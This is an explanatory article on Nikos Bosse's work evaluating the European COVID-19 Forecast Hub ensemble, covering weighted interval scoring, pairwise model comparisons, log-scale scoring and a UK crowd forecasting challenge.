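# Nikos Bosse and the evaluation of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble forecasts

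## What was the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and what did Nikos Bosse contribute?

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub was a public project that began collecting short-term forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries in March 2021. Independent teams submitted weekly forecasts from their models, called component models, in a standard format, and the Hub combined these into a single forecast, the Hub ensemble. Nikos Bosse, then a doctoral student at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), worked with colleagues to write the software package that scored the forecasts. He was also one of the many authors of the main evaluation, and he later tested the ensemble in his own studies.

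By early 2021 there were many epidemic forecasts, but they were hard to compare. One group might predict daily infections and another weekly deaths, and many didn't state their uncertainty in a usable way. A forecast hub deals with this by setting in advance what everyone should predict and how to report it. Researchers in the United States had run such projects for influenza and dengue before the pandemic, and COVID-19 hubs for the US and for Germany and Poland preceded the European one.

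### Who ran it and who could take part

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the European Union's agency for infectious disease, initiated and funded the Hub. Epiforecasts, a research group at LSHTM, set it up with an ECDC grant, and ECDC later took over its maintenance, according to ECDC's *covid19 forecast hub europe* code repository. LSHTM's launch announcement, *Forecasting COVID-19 cases and deaths in Europe* (2021), also lists the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Germany's Robert Koch Institute as collaborators. The first two brought experience from the American and the German-Polish hubs.

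Anyone could submit forecasts, provided they used the required format and included a short description of their model. The organisers wrote to forecasting teams they knew of in Europe and the US and advertised through ECDC's network. By 19 April 2021 they had 33 models. Some simulated how infection spreads through a population, others extrapolated statistically from past counts, and a few combined several models. Most of the teams came from universities and research institutes, though two contributors list themselves as independent researchers, one in Vienna and one in Davis, California.

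*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, eLife, 2023) is the main account of how the Hub worked and how well it did. It covers the 52 weeks from 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022. During that time ECDC cited the Hub's forecasts in its weekly reports on disease threats. In November 2023 ECDC launched a successor, RespiCast, which also covers influenza-like illness and other acute respiratory infections.

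### What a forecast looked like

Each week, teams could forecast newly reported cases and deaths in 32 countries (the EU and European Free Trade Association members plus the United Kingdom), one to four weeks ahead. They were free to choose which of the 256 combinations of quantity, country and horizon to forecast. Teams submitted on Mondays, but the forecast weeks ran from Sunday to Saturday, so the four horizons actually ended 5, 12, 19 and 26 days after submission, as *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* explains. The organisers checked the forecasts against the counts that Johns Hopkins University compiled for each country.

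The Hub asked for 23 predictive quantiles for each target, at levels from 1% to 99%. A 90% quantile of 1,200 cases means that the team saw a 90% chance of 1,200 cases or fewer. The middle quantile is the median, and the other 22 pair off into 11 central intervals. For example, the 25% and 75% quantiles bound the 50% interval, and the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles bound the 95% interval. In earlier American forecasting challenges, teams had instead given a probability for each of a fixed set of bins. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that sensible bins are hard to define in an acute outbreak, when counts differ enormously between places and from month to month. Quantiles need no bins, so the same format works equally well for a small country like Malta and a large one like Germany.

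A program checked every submission for errors such as negative counts or quantiles in the wrong order. Of the 48 models that took part over the year, 41 supplied all 23 quantiles. The ensemble used only complete sets and averaged them quantile by quantile.

### Scoring one forecast

Coverage is a simple check on forecasts. It is the share of outcomes that fell inside a given interval. A team's 95% intervals are well calibrated if they contain about 95% of the outcomes. If they contain only 70%, the team was overconfident and made them too narrow. A team was underconfident if its 50% intervals contain 80% of the outcomes. Sherratt and colleagues reported coverage for the 50% and 95% intervals.

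Coverage alone would be a poor way to rank teams because forecasters can easily game it. A forecaster could reach 95% coverage with uninformative forecasts by giving an interval from zero to ten million cases in 19 weeks out of 20 and one that could not contain the true number in the twentieth. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to make their intervals as narrow as their knowledge allows and no narrower, because on average they get the best score by reporting what they actually believe.

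The Hub's main score, the weighted interval score (WIS), is proper in this sense. Bracher and colleagues adapted it from older work in statistics for forecasts in this format. It starts from a score for a single interval with lower end *l* and upper end *u*. Write the interval's level as 1 − α, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. Then

IS = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

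The distance is zero if the outcome lies inside. Lower scores are better, so the first term charges for width and the second for missing. The WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median *m*, where *y* is the outcome:

WIS = [½ × |*y* − *m*| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] ÷ (K + ½)

For example, a team might forecast a median of 100 cases, with a 50% interval from 80 to 120 and a 95% interval from 50 to 160. If 130 cases follow, the median is off by 30, and the first term is half of that, 15. The 50% interval is 40 wide and the outcome lies 10 above it, so its interval score is 40 + 4 × 10 = 80, which is multiplied by a weight of 0.25 to give 20. The 95% interval contains the outcome, so its score is just its width, 110, which is multiplied by a weight of 0.025 to give 2.75. The three terms add up to 37.75, and dividing by 2.5, the divisor for two intervals, gives a WIS of 15.1. A real Hub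 forecast has 11 intervals, so its divisor is 11.5.

The score is measured in cases. Without intervals, the formula reduces to the distance between the median and the outcome, so a team that had predicted only "100" would have scored 30. The intervals roughly halved that score because they allowed for a count like 130. The score also splits into parts that help a modeller see what went wrong. Here, 5.1 points come from the widths of the intervals and 10 from predicting too low. If exactly 100 cases had followed, the score would still have been 5.1 because of the intervals' widths.

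A team gets its best expected score by reporting the interval it actually believes. If it raises the upper end of its 50% interval by one case, the width term goes up by 1, and the penalty goes down by 4 whenever the outcome lies above the interval. If the team thinks this has a 25% chance of happening, the expected drop in the penalty is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which exactly cancels the increase in width. The team can improve its expected score by raising the end if it thinks the chance is higher than 25%, or by lowering it if it thinks the chance is lower. It therefore does best by putting the upper end where it sees a 25% chance of a higher count, which is the definition of the upper end of a 50% interval.

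Other proper scores can rank forecasts differently from the WIS. Bracher and colleagues give the example of two forecasts, one centred on 60 and a somewhat narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The first does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, because its wider spread made 190 slightly less improbable. The second does better on the WIS, with 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles were closer to 190. If the numbers are hospital beds, the second forecast would have led to better preparation, which is the argument for using the WIS here. Someone who most wants to avoid a single confident miss might still choose the logarithmic score, which penalises such misses much more severely.

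The WIS measures error in cases or deaths, so large counts produce large scores. In one set of example forecasts for four countries, a very simple forecasting method had a mean WIS of about 28,500 for cases and 147 for deaths. An average over both would depend almost entirely on the case forecasts.

### Comparing teams that forecast different things

Participation was very uneven. Over time, the Hub received one-week forecasts of cases in Germany from 29 models, but four-week forecasts for Liechtenstein from only 12. Teams also joined late, skipped weeks or dropped out. This makes plain averages of forecast errors misleading even for a single country, since a team that forecast only in quiet weeks will have small errors whatever its skill.

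Suppose two models, A and B, are compared with a baseline, which is a simple reference forecast. The Hub's baseline repeated the last observed count at every horizon, with uncertainty that widened over time. A, B and the baseline score 12, 16 and 20 in a quiet week and 108, 144 and 180 in a busy week, so their means are 60, 80 and 100. If B doesn't forecast the busy week, its mean drops to 16 and it seems far better than A, although A beat it in the only week they both forecast.

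Sherratt and colleagues therefore used pairwise comparisons, a method adopted from the US hub. For every pair of models, the method divides one model's mean WIS by the other's, counting only the targets that both forecast. The geometric mean of a model's ratios (for three ratios, the cube root of their product) is its relative WIS. Dividing this by the baseline's relative WIS gives the scaled relative WIS. A value below 1 means the model performed better than the baseline. With complete data, the three forecasters score as follows.

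| Model (mean WIS) | Ratio to A | Ratio to B | Ratio to baseline | Relative WIS | Scaled relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (60) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| B (80) | 1.33 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Baseline (100) | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.28 | 1 |

When no model has missed a forecast, A's scaled result is 60/100. This holds only if each model's comparison with itself, which is always 1, counts as one of the ratios. Without those 1s, A would get 0.46. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) includes them in its definition of the measure, and its sample output agrees with that definition.

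If B skips the busy week, the ratios in the table stay the same. A's ratio to B now comes from the quiet week alone and is 12/16 = 0.75, and B's ratio to the baseline is 16/20 = 0.80, so B no longer appears to have an advantage.

The correction works this neatly only because B was equally good, relative to the others, in both weeks. If a team skips weeks when its model would have done badly, the comparison will still make the model look better than it is. Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only models that supplied at least half of the possible forecasts, partly so that every pair has some targets in common. The choice of baseline also matters, because a weaker one would make every model look better. Sherratt and colleagues concede that there is no obvious best choice for epidemics.

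They calculated the measure separately for each country, horizon and outcome, so that German case counts could not outweigh Finnish deaths. They also removed forecasts made around dates when the reported count later changed by more than 5%. Within each country, however, weeks with high counts still affect the measure most. Bosse later addressed this problem by scoring forecasts on a log scale.

### Bosse's share of the work

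The eLife paper lists the contributions of its 129 authors and credits Bosse with software, methodology, and review and editing of the text. The methodology credit does little to distinguish his role, since 121 authors have it, including nearly everyone who submitted forecasts, but only 14 have the software credit. The list doesn't specify which code each of them worked on, though ECDC names Bosse among seven direct contributors to the Hub's repository. Katharine Sherratt, also of LSHTM, is the only author credited with the formal analysis and the original draft, so the evaluation's findings come primarily from her analysis.

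His clearest contribution is scoringutils, a package for the statistical programming language R, which Sherratt and colleagues used to calculate their scores. Bosse is the first of six authors on the paper that describes it. Others had developed the WIS and the pairwise comparison, and Bosse's group built a tool that applies these methods correctly to other people's forecasts, however they were made. Given a table of forecasts and outcomes, the package checks the format, identifies the type of forecast, applies suitable scores, and can then summarise them by model, country or horizon. It also calculates coverage, splits the WIS into its parts, runs the pairwise comparisons and draws diagnostic plots. Other R packages already offered many scoring rules, but Bosse and colleagues describe theirs as the first with extensive support for quantile forecasts, the format the COVID-19 hubs collected.

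The paper also warns users about easy mistakes, such as summarising a model's scores by the median instead of the mean. The result is then usually no longer proper, so a forecaster could gain by misreporting. The package has stayed in use. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used it for all of the scoring in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance of combined...*, a study of the Hub with Bosse among its four authors.

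The package paper became the first of four in Bosse's doctoral thesis. In the thesis, *Navigating Uncertainty*, Bosse (2024) examines how to judge epidemic forecasts and how human judgement compares with mathematical models. The other three papers are a proposal to score forecasts on a log scale, which Bosse tested on Hub data, and two comparisons of human forecasters with model ensembles, the first in Germany and Poland and the second in the UK. The thesis does not include the eLife evaluation. Sebastian Funk, the senior author of that evaluation, supervised the thesis with Anne Cori and Edwin van Leeuwen, and a British health protection research unit, not ECDC, funded it. According to FutureSearch's *Nikos Bosse* page, Bosse worked on research strategy at the forecasting platform Metaculus while studying, then became a research engineer at the forecasting company FutureSearch.

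## How much better was the ensemble, and how quickly did accuracy fall?

The Hub ensemble was better than most of the individual models, but its lead over the baseline shrank at longer horizons, much more for cases than for deaths. Sherratt and colleagues compared 29 of the year's 48 models with the ensemble. The ensemble's median scaled relative WIS was 0.71, so its score was typically about 29% lower (better) than the baseline's. The median for the individual models was 1.04, so more often than not they did worse than the baseline.

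### The ensemble against the individual models

These medians summarise 2,139 scores, 256 for the ensemble and 1,883 for the 29 models. Each score covers one model's forecasts of one outcome (cases or deaths) in one country at one horizon, such as a team's forecasts of deaths in Poland two weeks ahead. The middle half of the ensemble's scores lie between 0.61 and 0.88, so at least three-quarters of its scores were better than the baseline's. The middle half of the models' scores lie between 0.82 and 1.36.

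The ensemble beat 83% of the models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths. These percentages are based on 886 scores from 23 models for cases and 763 scores from 20 models for deaths, counting only models that supplied all 23 quantiles. Including models that left out some quantiles lowers the percentages to 80% and 88%.

The 83% is a share of scores, not of models. A model that covered all 32 countries at all four horizons has 128 scores for cases, while a model for one country has at most four. Models that forecast for many countries therefore dominate the comparison. A model for only the Czech Republic would hardly change the 83%, even if it beat the ensemble at every horizon.

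Within each country, the ensemble was usually among the best forecasts but rarely the best at everything.

| Countries (out of 32) where the ensemble beat... | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of models, across all horizons | 22 | 30 |
| every model, across all horizons | 3 | 8 |
| 75% of models, two weeks ahead | 25 | 30 |
| every model, two weeks ahead | 12 | 26 |

In 29 of the 32 countries, at least one model's case forecasts matched or beat the ensemble's at some horizon. A user could sometimes have done better with a single model, but only by knowing in advance which one to choose.

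The amount of evidence behind these counts varies a lot. For cases in Germany one week ahead, Sherratt and colleagues had 592 forecasts from 15 models. For deaths in Finland two weeks ahead, they had 24 forecasts from six models, so coming first there could easily be luck.

One contributing team made its own comparison using a simpler measure, the absolute error of case forecasts one and two weeks ahead. In *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases allow accurate 2-week predictions of COVID-19*, the team reports that its model had a lower error than the average of the others, but that the median ensemble beat every individual model overall.

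### From one week ahead to four

| | Scaled relative WIS, 1 week | Scaled relative WIS, 4 weeks | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 | About right at one week, then increasingly too low | About right at one week, then increasingly too low |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 | Too high at short horizons, closer to 50% at longer ones | About right at every horizon |

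For cases, the ensemble's advantage over the baseline fell from 38% one week ahead to 10% four weeks ahead. For deaths, it fell only from 31% to 24%. Sherratt and colleagues conclude that, beyond two weeks, users should give more weight to the death forecasts.

They describe the performance on deaths as stable, but the scores are ratios to the baseline, which also gets less accurate at longer horizons because last week's count is a poorer guide to next month than to next week. Suppose the baseline's WIS for deaths rises from 10 at one week to 25 at four. With ratios of 0.69 and 0.76, the ensemble's WIS would rise from 6.9 to 19, nearly tripling even though the ratio changes little.

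The ensemble's error did grow considerably. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, the paper that proposes the log scale, Bosse and co-authors estimated how the ensemble's ordinary WIS depended on the size of the number it predicted. They used Hub forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022 and fitted this equation separately for each outcome and horizon:

log(WIS) = α + β × log(median forecast)

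For deaths, α rose from −1.146 at one week to −0.602 at four weeks, and β rose from 0.832 to 0.891. For a median forecast of 100 deaths, the equation gives a typical WIS of about 15 one week ahead and 33 four weeks ahead. For a median forecast of 10,000 cases, it gives about 1,350 and 5,000. So the error on deaths more than doubled between one and four weeks ahead, although the relative score looks stable over those horizons, and the error on cases nearly quadrupled.

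Coverage doesn't depend on the baseline, so it is better evidence that deaths were easier to forecast than cases. A hospital planner could take the 95% interval for deaths roughly at face value even four weeks ahead, but the interval for cases was too narrow by then.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast

Sherratt and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how quickly COVID-19 spreads. Its serial interval, the time between one person falling ill and someone they infect falling ill, is typically less than a week. A four-week forecast of cases therefore spans at least four rounds of infection. Beyond two weeks, it stays accurate only if transmission and case detection are both stable, but in Europe that year they often changed quickly.

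Errors in the assumed growth rate also compound. If a forecast is based on cases growing by 10% a week and they actually grow by 30%, it is 15% too low after one week and 49% too low after four.

Deaths follow infections after a longer and more variable delay than reported cases do. A sudden jump in infections produces a sharp rise in reported cases, but the resulting deaths spread out over a longer period, so death counts fluctuate less. Death counts also contained fewer errors and needed fewer corrections than case counts. The gradual rise in vaccination made the trend in deaths change more slowly, which may have helped models that extrapolate trends.

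Smoother data can't be the whole explanation, because it makes the baseline more accurate too. To stay well ahead of the baseline at four weeks, the ensemble needed some information about future deaths. Reported cases could provide it, since many of the people who would die in the coming weeks had already tested positive. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, note that American models of deaths generally used local case reports, whereas routine surveillance offered no clear early signal for cases themselves. These explanations are plausible, but Sherratt and colleagues did not test theirs against the scores.

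### Turning points and the American experience

The European forecasts worked well while the epidemic was steady but poorly when it changed direction, especially at longer horizons. The study year included several such changes, as the Delta variant became dominant, vaccination altered the relationship between infections, cases and deaths, and Omicron then spread while immunity was waning. These changes affected countries at different times and to different degrees.

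The individual models varied widely in how well they anticipated new variants, so the ensemble was very uncertain in these periods. It could still miss a change of direction, as it did in July 2021, when its two-week forecasts for Germany failed to predict an upswing.

Sherratt and colleagues assessed forecasts around turning points by visually comparing them with outcomes, and did not score periods of growth and decline separately. Lopez and colleagues scored these periods separately for the US, using 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases made between July 2020 and December 2021. They classified each week in each state as rising, peak, falling or low, using estimates of the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects).

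Most models did worst when cases were rising, generally predicting too few, and next worst when cases were falling, generally predicting too many. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 50% of the time. The baseline always predicted no change, but it beat most models in rising and falling phases because its wider intervals contained the outcome more often.

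Over the whole period, only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level. The American ensemble was one of them and, like the European ensemble, was among the most reliable forecasts. But in November 2020, the 95% intervals of its one-week-ahead forecasts contained fewer than half of the outcomes.

In September 2021 the American organisers removed case forecasts more than one week ahead from their main ensemble because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. In December 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped posting case forecasts. The European Hub continued to forecast cases four weeks ahead, and ECDC noted in its weekly reports that these forecasts were more uncertain than those for deaths.

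The American results also suggest caution about the European ensemble's good coverage of cases at one week. Sherratt and colleagues calculated coverage over the whole year, so it could average about 95% even if the intervals were too wide in quiet months and too narrow during a surge.

### How far to trust the figures

Sherratt and colleagues did not formally test whether the differences between scores could be due to chance. They mentioned the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare the accuracy of two forecasters, but thought it unclear how best to apply it to many models. The scores are not independent, so having many of them doesn't rule out chance. A model that forecast Omicron poorly would probably have scored badly in several countries and at several horizons at once. The ensemble's lead is large and appears in most countries, so it is unlikely to be an accident, but we can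 be less confident about small differences.

The European medians of 0.71 and 1.04 could have been quite different with another baseline. *Mind the Baseline*, a 2025 preprint, compares ten kinds of baseline using data from COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline chosen.

The 83% and 91% should be less sensitive to the choice of baseline, because they compare the ensemble with other models in the same country and at the same horizon, where the method divides all scores by the same baseline result. They may still depend on it somewhat, because the baseline also takes part in the pairwise comparisons and the preprint found that some baselines changed the rankings substantially.

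Excluding forecasts made around revised data also makes the test somewhat easier than real life, because people using a forecast at the time could not know which counts would later change. Bosse and co-authors lost about 13% of the observations for both cases and deaths when they removed the Hub's flagged anomalies and any negative counts from their longer dataset.

Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University, who reviewed the paper, noted that American influenza forecasters expect revisions and judge forecasts against the final counts. Sherratt and colleagues replied that excluding the affected forecasts seemed fairest, though they accepted Shaman's approach as valid. In the American study of cases, Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis of epidemic phases without the revised weeks and got essentially the same results. This is somewhat reassuring, although European data may have behaved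 differently.

The ensemble's method also changed during the year. The organisers combined forecasts using the mean until 26 July 2021, when they switched to the median because a few extreme forecasts had made the ensemble's uncertainty far too wide. The headline figures describe the forecasts as published, so they cover both methods. Becker and colleagues reanalysed data from the same year for five countries and rebuilt the ensemble with the median throughout to remove this break.

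The evaluation also can't show why some models did better than others. Teams had supplied only short descriptions of their methods. The organisers did not record whether teams changed their models during the year, so one model's score could cover several versions of it. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, a 2025 preprint also led by Sherratt, addresses part of this problem. It classifies 47 Hub models by their structure and by whether they forecast for one country or several, and compares 181,851 of their predictions, adjusting for country, horizon and epidemic situation.

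### Was another ensemble study needed?

Both peer reviewers thought the methods were sound. Their main concern was novelty, because studies elsewhere had already reported very similar findings about ensembles. Shaman, who co-authored the American study of case forecasts, asked, "do we need another report on multi-model 'ensembling'? I'm not sure." But Shaman considered the work more substantive than many studies of long-term pandemic scenarios, and left the decision to the editor.

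Sherratt and colleagues agreed that their findings added "depth rather than breadth" to the evidence. They argued that the project was unprecedented for European policymakers because it covered many countries and aimed to inform public health across the continent, and they expanded the paper to explain this. eLife's editors accepted the paper, judging that its conclusions were well supported and that its results agreed with those from other countries.

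The reply is reasonable, though it largely concedes Shaman's point about novelty. By 2023 it was no surprise that an ensemble could beat most of its component models. It was still useful to know that this held across 32 countries with different epidemics and reporting systems, and that case forecasts lost most of their advantage within a month.

Later research found a similar result for other illnesses. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers two winters of forecasts for 26 countries from ECDC's successor hub. The hub's ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds.

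## Did the ensemble hold up under another score and against human forecasters?

The Hub ensemble still ranked first when Bosse and five co-authors rescored the Hub's forecasts by relative instead of absolute error. It performed about as well as a crowd of human forecasters in the UK, and which of the two did better depended mainly on whether forecasts were scored by relative or absolute error. In an earlier study in Germany and Poland, a smaller crowd beat an ensemble of models at forecasting cases but not deaths. Bosse led all three studies, from design to first draft.

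### Why raw counts favour large countries and epidemic peaks

Because the WIS is measured in cases or deaths, an average over many forecasts depends mostly on the ones with the largest numbers. A forecast that is 10% off when a country reports 200,000 cases has an error of 20,000, while a much worse forecast that is 50% off when a country reports 1,000 cases has an error of only 500.

The same thing happens over time within one country. Large errors in weeks near a peak dominate the average, while a forecaster who misses the start of a wave is penalized little because the numbers are still low. Bracher and colleagues consider this an advantage because it directs attention to the places and weeks with the most illness. But a health ministry may care most about being warned while cases are still few.

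Raw counts also treat forecasts that are too high more harshly than forecasts that are too low. Suppose a region has 50 cases this week and 100 cases two weeks later. One forecaster had predicted 200 and another had predicted 50, meaning no change. Their absolute errors are 100 and 50, so the second forecaster seems twice as good, although both were wrong by a factor of two. If we take natural logarithms first, the errors are equal:

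|log 200 − log 100| = |log 50 − log 100| = 0.69

In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse and co-authors propose taking the logarithm of every predictive quantile and of the outcome, then applying the usual WIS formula. They call the result a score on the log scale, and the usual WIS a score on the natural scale.

### What a log-scale score measures

A score on the log scale is close to a relative error. In the example, dividing each absolute error by the average of forecast and outcome gives 0.67 in both cases (100/150 and 50/75). This measure, the symmetric percentage error, stays close to the log error even when forecast and outcome differ by a factor of two or three.

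The log error also shows how well a forecaster predicted the speed of the epidemic. If a count starts at *y*₀ and grows at an average rate *r*, it reaches *y*₀ × exp(*rt*) after time *t*. Both the forecast and the outcome start from the same *y*₀, which cancels when we subtract their logarithms, so

log error = *t* × |forecast growth rate − actual growth rate|

In the example, cases doubled in two weeks, which is a growth rate of 0.35 per week. The forecaster who predicted 200 cases expected a rate of 0.69, and the one who predicted 50 expected zero. Both were off by 0.35 per week, which adds up to 0.69 over two weeks. For a modeller whose task is to estimate growth, comparing these errors is fairer than comparing the absolute errors of 100 and 50 cases.

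The third argument for the log scale is that it gives each forecast a more similar weight. The weights would be equal if the typical error grew in proportion to the number predicted (β = 1 in the equation that Bosse and co-authors fitted to the ensemble's WIS). Their estimates of β lie between 0.83 and 0.89, so errors grow slightly more slowly than the counts, and small counts get somewhat higher scores on the log scale. For cases, expected log-scale scores at medians of 10 and 100,000 differ by a factor of about two, compared with more than ten when square roots are used instead of logarithms.

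Zero has no logarithm, and small countries often report zero deaths in a week. The researchers therefore added 1 to every forecast and outcome and used log(*x* + 1). This hardly affects larger numbers. The two errors in the example become 0.688 and 0.683 instead of 0.693. When numbers are very small, the log scale can give small errors a large penalty. Predicting two deaths when one occurs gets about the same penalty as predicting 1,500 when 1,000 occur.

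The forecasts and outcomes must be log-transformed before scoring, because taking the logarithm of a finished WIS gives an improper score. Suppose one forecaster has a WIS of 10 every week, while another alternates between 1 and 30. The steady forecaster has the better average, 10 against 15.5. But if we average the logarithms of the scores, the erratic one wins with 1.70 against 2.30, because the logarithm gives more weight to a near-perfect week and less to a bad one. This encourages forecasters to risk intervals that are too narrow. In a simulation where the right spread for the forecast was 1, a forecaster who stated 0.9 got the best expected result. Transforming first avoids the problem because it only changes the quantity to predict from a count to its logarithm.

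### How the rankings changed

Bosse and co-authors applied the log scale to Hub forecasts for 32 countries over 92 weeks, from March 2021 to December 2022. They kept only the seven models that had forecast both outcomes at all four horizons in every country on at least 46 dates. They also removed the roughly 13% of observations with anomalies. The seven models included the ensemble and the baseline, which left only five others to compare with the ensemble.

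For a single forecast, such as deaths in Austria two weeks ahead, the models usually ranked in much the same order on both scales. The order changed considerably once the researchers averaged scores over countries and weeks, and more so at longer horizons. Missed upswings affected scores more on the log scale, and overshooting after a peak affected them less. The ensemble's failure to predict the July 2021 upswing in Germany barely affected its score on the natural scale but stood out on the log scale.

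ILM-EKF and the baseline moved the most in the case rankings when forecasts were scored on the log scale. ILM-EKF rose because the log scale penalizes overshooting less. The baseline fell because its intervals often reached down to zero when counts were low, which makes them wide on the log scale. With 1 added to each count before taking the log, an interval from 0 to 20 cases is as wide as one from 1,000 to about 21,000. The researchers ranked two-week-ahead forecasts, and the ensemble remained first on both scales for cases and deaths.

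Scores rose with the horizon on both scales. Log scores for cases and deaths are roughly comparable, which raw scores are not, so they also show where the difficulty lies. The researchers' fitted equations imply these typical scores:

| Typical log-scale WIS | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of 10,000 cases | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Median forecast of 100 deaths | 0.21 | 0.45 |

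One week ahead, the relative errors for cases and deaths were about the same size. By four weeks, they had roughly tripled for cases and doubled for deaths. This supports Sherratt and colleagues' conclusion that deaths were easier to forecast at long horizons, and it doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

The offset of 1 is a convention, and a different offset would shift the weight between countries. With an offset of 0.001, the smallest countries would matter most. With a very large offset, such as ten times the median count, the weights would be nearly the same as on the natural scale. The baseline dropped in the ranking partly because of the chosen offset. The researchers suggest an offset of 10 as a possible remedy, which would reduce the width of a 0–20 interval on the log scale from 3.04 to 1.10.

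The researchers also deleted a few wildly wrong forecasts, such as those with a median more than 20 times an outcome above 10, or less than a fiftieth of an outcome above 50. These were fewer than 0.2% of each model's forecasts but distorted the averages. The researchers wanted to show what the logarithm does in ordinary conditions, and they state that a real evaluation should usually keep such forecasts. The ranking therefore leaves out the worst failures, which a user would want to know about. The deletions probably didn't put the ensemble first. If anything, they should have helped its competitors, because a single model is more likely than a combination of many forecasts to be wrong by a factor of 20.

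Bosse and co-authors recommend using the log scale alongside the natural scale. A hospital manager who needs beds may care about absolute numbers, while someone watching for the next wave may care about growth. Bosse acknowledges in the thesis that nobody has tested whether policymakers find the log scores more meaningful.

### The UK Crowd Forecasting Challenge

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* compares the Hub ensemble with people who made their own forecasts through a web application. Bosse and colleagues ran a public tournament with small cash prizes, in 13 weekly rounds from 24 May to 16 August 2021. Participants forecast UK cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They could consult anything they liked, including models, so the study doesn't cleanly separate human judgement from modelling.

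Participants could forecast in two ways. In a direct forecast, they adjusted the centre and width of a probability distribution for each week. The application initially showed the last observed value with some uncertainty around it. In the other method, they predicted the reproduction number, and a computer model converted it into cases and deaths. The researchers combined the individual forecasts by taking the median at each quantile.

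Forecasts came from 90 accounts, but the typical participant submitted once, and only two people took part in all 13 weeks. Between 6 and 51 people participated each week, with a median of 17. Four of the study's authors, including Bosse, also competed and supplied 118 of the 535 forecasts. One of them, Sebastian Funk, was among the three prizewinners, all of whom donated their prizes.

The table shows the crowd's WIS divided by the Hub ensemble's, so a value below 1 means that the people did better.

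| Outcome, horizon and scale | Whole crowd | Direct forecasts only | Reproduction-number forecasts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 2 weeks, natural | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Cases, 2 weeks, log | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Cases, 4 weeks, natural | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Cases, 4 weeks, log | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks, natural | 1.06 | 0.89 | 2.10 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks, log | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
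| Deaths, 4 weeks, natural | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.82 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks, log | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.51 |

The Hub ensemble beat the whole crowd in all four comparisons on the natural scale, but the crowd won three of the four on the log scale. For cases, this difference came from the course of the UK epidemic that summer. Cases rose steeply, peaked on 17 July and then fell, which nobody predicted well. Both the ensemble and the crowd forecast too few cases early on and far too many just after the peak. The ensemble's case forecasts tended to be lower than the crowd's, so it was penalised less for overshooting, which dominates scores on the natural scale, and more for missing the rise, which matters more on the log scale. Forecasts made on 19 July for the week ending 31 July had an especially large effect on the natural-scale averages.

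Neither the ensemble nor the crowd was clearly better at estimating uncertainty. Two weeks ahead, their 90% intervals each contained only 9 of the 13 case counts. For deaths, the ensemble's intervals contained all 13 counts and the crowd's contained 10, so the ensemble's were probably somewhat too wide and the crowd's too narrow.

These are small differences from one country in one summer. On the natural scale, the ensemble's average WIS for cases two weeks ahead was 38,200 and the crowd's was 40,100. The scores varied far more than that from week to week, with standard deviations of 55,600 and 69,400. The ensemble's rank also varied more than the crowd's. Among the four sets of forecasts (the ensemble and the three in the table), the ensemble came first for cases in four of the 13 weeks but last in five or six, depending on the scale. The whole crowd came first twice and was never last.

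The whole crowd's forecast was part of the Hub ensemble, which further complicates the comparison. The ensemble typically combined nine models for UK cases and ten for deaths, including the crowd's. While the Hub was still using the mean, the crowd therefore made up roughly a ninth of the ensemble's case forecast. Bosse and colleagues point out that this may have made the crowd and the ensemble look more alike than they were. The ensemble included only the submission labelled as the whole crowd, but that submission contained both the direct and the reproduction-number forecasts, so neither of those is fully independent of the ensemble either.

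### Experts and forecasts of the reproduction number

Of the 90 participants, 21 described themselves as experts, meaning they worked in infectious disease modelling or had professional experience in a related field. People had joined at different times, so comparing their average scores would have been misleading. The researchers instead combined the experts' forecasts into one forecast and everyone else's into another, with a median of 8 experts and 10 or 11 others per week.

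The experts' forecast scored better than the others' in seven of eight comparisons, which covered cases and deaths at two and four weeks on both scales. Many of these leads were small. For cases two weeks ahead, the experts' WIS relative to the whole crowd was 1.08 on the log scale, against 1.14 for the others. The experts scored worse only for deaths two weeks ahead on the log scale, at 1.29 against 1.06. The difference was clearest in the intervals for cases. Two weeks ahead, the experts' 90% intervals contained 10 of the 13 outcomes, and the others' contained 7.

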